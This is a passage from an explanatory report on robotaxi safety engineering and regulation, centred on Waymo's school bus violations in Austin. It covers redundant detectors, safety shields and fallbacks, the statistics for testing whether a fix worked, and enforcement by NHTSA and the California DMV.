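Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, since low sun or a bus at an odd angle can defeat both. If m is the miss rate of each detector and c is the correlation between their failures, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the chance that both miss is

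m² + c·m·(1 − m)

| Correlation | Both miss | Buses passed in 2,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared detector) | 2% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 5 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% | 0.8 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint failure rate almost six times as high as it would be if the failures were independent. Two networks that share cameras and training recordings might be much more correlated than that.

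Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on independence. They call for at least two independent subsystems to detect any object, and aim for no more than one fatal error in a billion hours. If each subsystem fails about once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can realistically record enough driving to check the 32,000-hour rate, but not enough to check the billion-hour rate directly.

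Independent sensing is easier for obstacles than for signals. The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues relies mostly on the policy's own perception, but it also uses radar to detect solid objects of any kind. In one test, the policy mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard stopped the car because radar detected the wall. Neither radar nor lidar can tell whether a bus's lights are red. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much". For a school bus, independent evidence could come from the shape of the extended stop arm in the lidar data, a second camera network trained on different recordings, or a radio message from the bus.

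Using two detectors also produces more false stops. If either can stop the car, and each raises a false alarm for 1% of inactive buses, the car stops unnecessarily for about 2% of them. That seems acceptable at a school bus, where a false alarm usually means a short wait, but not on a freeway.

Perfect perception wouldn't remove every failure either. When *AutoAgent0* received the true scene from the simulator, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, but it still averaged 0.11 collisions per route.

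### When no legal action is left

A hard constraint can rule out everything the car is able to do. Suppose a car must stop before reaching a bus with its red lights on, but the lights come on when the car is 8 metres away and doing 12 metres per second. Even at its braking limit of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so it will reach the bus at 6.9 metres per second or more whatever command it is given.

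A program that only deletes illegal actions would have nothing left to choose from here, so it needs a fallback, such as a priority order like the rulebooks described earlier. If avoiding harm to people ranks first, the car brakes as hard as it safely can, although it will still break the school bus rule. To keep the exception narrow, the software should use this order only after determining from speed and distance that no legal action exists.

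Fallbacks need their own testing. In *AutoAgent0*, replacing a simple controlled stop with a randomly chosen recovery manoeuvre raised collisions from 0.05 to 0.21 per route. Letting a vision-language model choose the manoeuvre and revise it after each rejection gave the highest success rate, but there were still 0.145 collisions per route. The model also took seconds to decide, which is acceptable once the car has stopped but too slow while it is approaching a junction.

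Stopping may be dangerous, for example on a freeway or a railway crossing. The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues can only slow the car along the planned path. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, the guard found no acceptable command and stopped the car there. In the simulation this ended in a timeout, but on a real road the stopped car could face oncoming traffic.

The best reply is for the shield to act earlier. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 38 metres if the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but only about 14 metres if it brakes at 4. A shield that detects the problem soon enough to brake gently is much safer for the traffic behind. It can also keep the car off a railway crossing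 until there is room on the far side. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues plans ahead in this way, as long as its model includes the train and the traffic behind.

### Rules with lawful exceptions

A shield that enforces "never enter on red" will hold the car at the line even when a police officer waves it through. Engineers have to add an exception for police officers, but the shield will then allow a violation whenever the car mistakes someone else for an officer.

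The two detectors can help if either one can impose a stop but both must confirm an exception before the car is released. If each wrongly reports an exception 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the car goes by mistake in 0.04% of cases. It will also miss some genuine signals to go, which will hold up traffic. If it then asks a remote assistance agent, the agent's answer should count as only one of the two confirmations.

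Engineers can also rely on the exceptions that the car can measure well. Lidar and radar, for example, can confirm that a bus has moved off. On East Oltorf Street, a shield that required such confirmation would have kept the Waymo stopped after the agent answered "No", until the bus drove away or the car's cameras confirmed that the signals were off.

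## Testing whether a fix has worked

After any fix, someone has to measure how often the car still breaks the rule. Waymo and the Austin school district never agreed on how to do this. The district counted violations and Waymo said its cars had improved, but neither has published an exact count of the stopped school buses the cars encountered.

### What to count

The most useful figure is violations per encounter, where an encounter is each time the rule applies to the car. Violations per mile can fall even if the car behaves no better around school buses. If a company doubles its mileage by adding night service, when no school buses run, its school-bus violations per mile halve.

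The violations and the encounters also have to come from the same places and dates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but cautions that all the miles are from California while the incidents are from several jurisdictions. Some incidents are near misses that police would never have recorded for a human driver, so the rate is hard to compare with human crash rates.

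Before the update goes out, the testers should write down four things:

1. What counts as an encounter. It might be any time the car comes within 50 metres of a stopped bus with active signals, whether or not the car notices the bus.
2. What counts as a violation, and whether passing both stop arms of one bus counts once or twice.
3. The highest acceptable violation rate, and how many encounters they will observe.
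4. How many needless stops they will accept, since a car that stops for every parked bus would do well on violations alone.

Testers can find the encounters by matching the car's position log against the bus's records of where it stopped and when its signals were on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, notes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the Austin district has apparently had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Matching the records finds encounters in which the car never recognised the bus, which would be missing from the car's own list of school buses.

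Testers need to set the passing standard in advance because a faulty system will sometimes do well for a month by chance. A car that illegally passes one stopped school bus in every 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a violation. If the company can pick the best of ten such periods, the chance that at least one has no violations rises to about 40%.

### The rule of three

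Suppose the car breaks the rule with probability p at each encounter, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

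p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

Waymo's safety chief told senators that the company's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so it could observe 3,000 encounters within a week or two. But at 2,000 encounters a week, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still means two illegal passes a week, so a fleet of that size needs a stricter threshold.

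A test that allows no violations also fails many good systems. A car with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a violation. A longer test that allows one or two violations can give the same assurance that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a good system is more likely to pass it.

| Violations allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a car with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
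|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

This allowance is only for estimating the rate. Each violation still breaks the law, and engineers still have to find its cause.

The independence assumption is weak because every car in the fleet runs much the same software. If the cars pass the same 50 bus stops every day, testers learn much less from 3,000 encounters than they would from 3,000 different stops. Testers also need to count unusual encounters separately. If a bus seen from a side street makes up 1% of encounters, 3,000 encounters without a violation include only about 30 of that kind, and the upper bound on the violation rate for them is about 10%.

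### Comparing before and after

Suppose a company updates its software to stop cars from pulling out to make way for a bus, and records these invented results:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Violations from making way | 15 | 0 |
| Violations from missed signals | 5 | 30 |
| All violations | 20 | 30 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 2.0 | 0.5 |

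The rate of violations per encounter fell by three-quarters after the update. Of the 50 violations, 30 came after it, but so did six-sevenths of the encounters. If the update had done nothing, about 7 violations should have come before it and 43 after. The chance of seeing 20 or more before it would then be less than 1 in 100,000, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

The update removed one cause and left the other as common as before, at 0.5 violations per 1,000 encounters. With 30 violations in 60,000 encounters, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.7 per 1,000. The car therefore meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 but not one of 1 in 10,000.

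With smaller numbers, the comparison may not show whether the fix worked. If violations fell from six in 3,000 encounters to two in 3,000, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in seven.

### No citations since March

Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo answered the federal recall query in November 2026 by saying it had "received no citations since March". That statement came about 32 weeks after the start of April. School buses ran for about 22 of those weeks, because the summer holiday lasts about ten.

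Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week in the autumn of 2025, a rate that would produce 33 in 22 weeks. The rate then fell to five violations in the nine weeks to mid-January, which would still produce about 12 in 22 weeks. If 12 were expected, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 100,000. So if Waymo's statement is right, and Austin's cameras and police kept working as before, the violation rate there had really fallen further. By the rule of three, the citation rate is probably below 3/22 a week, or about one every seven weeks.

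That limit applies to citations, and violations may be more common. Koopman suspects that many violations go unrecorded where buses don't carry enforcement cameras. A lack of citations in California before July 2026 is also weak evidence of compliance because, according to the Miami Herald, police there only gained a way to act against driverless cars for moving violations that month.

Waymo may also have reduced the number of encounters, for instance by keeping its cars away from bus routes at pick-up times, as Koopman suggested. That would cut citations without making the cars better at stopping.

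Fleet growth has the opposite effect, because more cars should mean more citations. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025 as use of the service surged, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Those totals don't show whether the average car parked worse. If the Austin fleet grew during 2026, a run without citations is stronger evidence that the fix worked than the calculation above suggests.

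Waymo also didn't say in its statement which change worked, and the November 2025 update did not address every known cause. Waymo could answer most of these questions by publishing monthly counts of encounters and violations for each city, sorted by cause.

### Cameras, logs, simulation and test tracks

Stop-arm cameras provide the most independent evidence, because the school district controls them. But according to the NTSB, they capture vehicles that fail to stop or stay stopped, so they don't show how many vehicles stopped legally. They also can't show what the car perceived, and many buses don't have them.

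Company logs can provide data on encounters, causes and near misses for the whole fleet, but the company decides what to search for and what to hand over. In 2023, the California DMV took away the driverless permit of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the decision followed claims that Cruise had shown a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

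Testers can use cameras and logs together to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose the cameras catch 12 violations, the logs catch 10, and 6 appear in both. The cameras caught 6 of the 10 in the logs, or 60%. If they catch 60% of all violations, the total is 12/0.6 = 20. The two sources together found 16, so both missed 4. The real total will be higher if the same conditions cause both sources to miss violations, such as when a bus has no camera and the car also fails to recognise it.

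Simulation is the best way to check whether a particular cause is gone, because engineers can run thousands of encounters with buses and change one detail at a time. As with regression suites, a clean result applies only to buses like the simulated ones.

A closed-course test uses real sensors and a real bus, and the testers know exactly when the bus's signals were on, but it yields few encounters. In the Austin parking lot session, Waymo had two cars for four hours. If each had approached a bus every two minutes, they would have completed 240 runs, and a perfect score would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 1.25%. More violations followed on the street, which is consistent with good results in the parking lot.

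These sources work best in sequence. Simulation and closed-course tests can show that an update is ready for the road, and matched bus and car records can then show whether it works there. Koopman argues that school districts are justified in wanting to watch Waymo validate its next attempted fix. A district that supplies the bus records would be in a good position to do that.

### Does a good average excuse a violation?

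Waymo's main defence is its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

The newest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo summarises its results as 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

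The comparison is limited because it leaves out freeways and its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Still, the difference is large, and it supports Waymo's best argument, that taking its cars off the road also hurts people. In Austin, Waymo's cars had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If the pause the school district wanted had replaced 100,000 Waymo miles a week with miles driven by average human drivers, there would have been about one extra injury crash every four weeks.

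That estimate is probably too high, because robotaxis drive many miles empty. In California, only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 had passengers aboard, according to the California State Assembly. If human drivers covered only the passenger miles, there would be about one extra crash every eight weeks. That would still be a real harm, whereas Waymo's school bus violations had injured nobody.

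Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation. A person who illegally passes a school bus can't get out of the ticket by pointing to a clean record elsewhere. He also objects that Waymo drove most of its miles on earlier software. The school bus recall supports this objection, because the fault Waymo reported arrived in a new release after the fleet had already driven 100 million miles.

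A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked him whether rare failures are worth accepting if the overall result is far fewer deaths. Koopman replied that the net effect will take years to establish, and that in the meantime society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, even if that isn't the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. This is a reasonable prediction about public opinion, but it doesn't answer the question.

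The Austin district had a stronger reply, because it asked Waymo only to pause during school bus hours, not to leave the city. In the letter that Ekbatani quotes, the district's lawyer objected to Waymo "endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix". Waymo's crash record is a good reason to let its cars operate in Austin, but it doesn't show that they needed to operate near school buses before the fix worked. A narrower limit, such as avoiding active bus stops, might have protected the children while restricting the cars much less than a pause of eight hours a day.

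Crash records also can't show whether the cars obey the school bus law, because a car can illegally pass hundreds of buses without hitting anyone. Waymo states that its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

In December 2025, Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios. By January, in the statement Koopman quotes, it said only that it was "invested in demonstrating" such performance. Waymo has not published the human violation rate it used for the comparison.

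Koopman makes the opposite comparison. Austin's 24 violations came from about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, while the roughly 7,000 citations issued to everyone else came to about one per 100 residents. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day and meets more buses than a typical resident does. If it met six times as many, the gap would shrink from twelvefold to twofold. Most of the 24 violations also happened before the update was complete, so they can't be used to test Waymo's claim about the updated software.

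Koopman's other figure comes from the district's police, who found that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. He concludes that people learn from a ticket and Waymo's cars did not. But some of those people may not have met another stopped bus with a camera. The figure still shows why Waymo's repeated violations worried the district, since one correction to shared software should improve every car at once.

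Testers should judge a fix by the violation rate. A careful driver doesn't knowingly pass a stopped school bus, so the highest acceptable rate should be as close to zero as testers can verify, even if many human drivers do worse.

### Who can enforce the rule

NHTSA can press for a wider recall or a better remedy, but it has to show an unreasonable safety risk, and the process may take a year or more. The NTSB plans to issue safety recommendations after its school bus investigation, but it can't compel companies to follow them.

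Local police can act on a single violation. In Austin the fine is $300, so 24 violations would cost $7,200, which gives a company of Waymo's size little incentive to comply. A human driver who collects enough violations can also lose their licence, and the closest equivalent for a robotaxi company is its state permit.

On 1 July 2026, California linked police reports to that permit through notices of noncompliance. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a moving violation leaves a notice with the car's registration papers, gives it to a manufacturer's representative at the scene, or sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. A manufacturer that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

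The notice carries no set penalty. The DMV said it would investigate each notice and decide what the company had to correct (The Washington Times, 2026). If the company failed to do so, the DMV said, it could restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV relies on the company to report its own violations. No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public.

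The DMV also gained more precise powers in April 2026. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can cut the size of a fleet, limit its roads, weather or hours, or require a human test driver on board. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard".

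To have a restriction lifted, a company has to submit data on how it has corrected the problem. Waymo will find this harder for freeway closures than for school buses. It has stopped driverless freeway service everywhere, so its passenger cars no longer encounter freeway closures. The data will have to come from simulation, closed courses and any supervised freeway driving the regulators allow.
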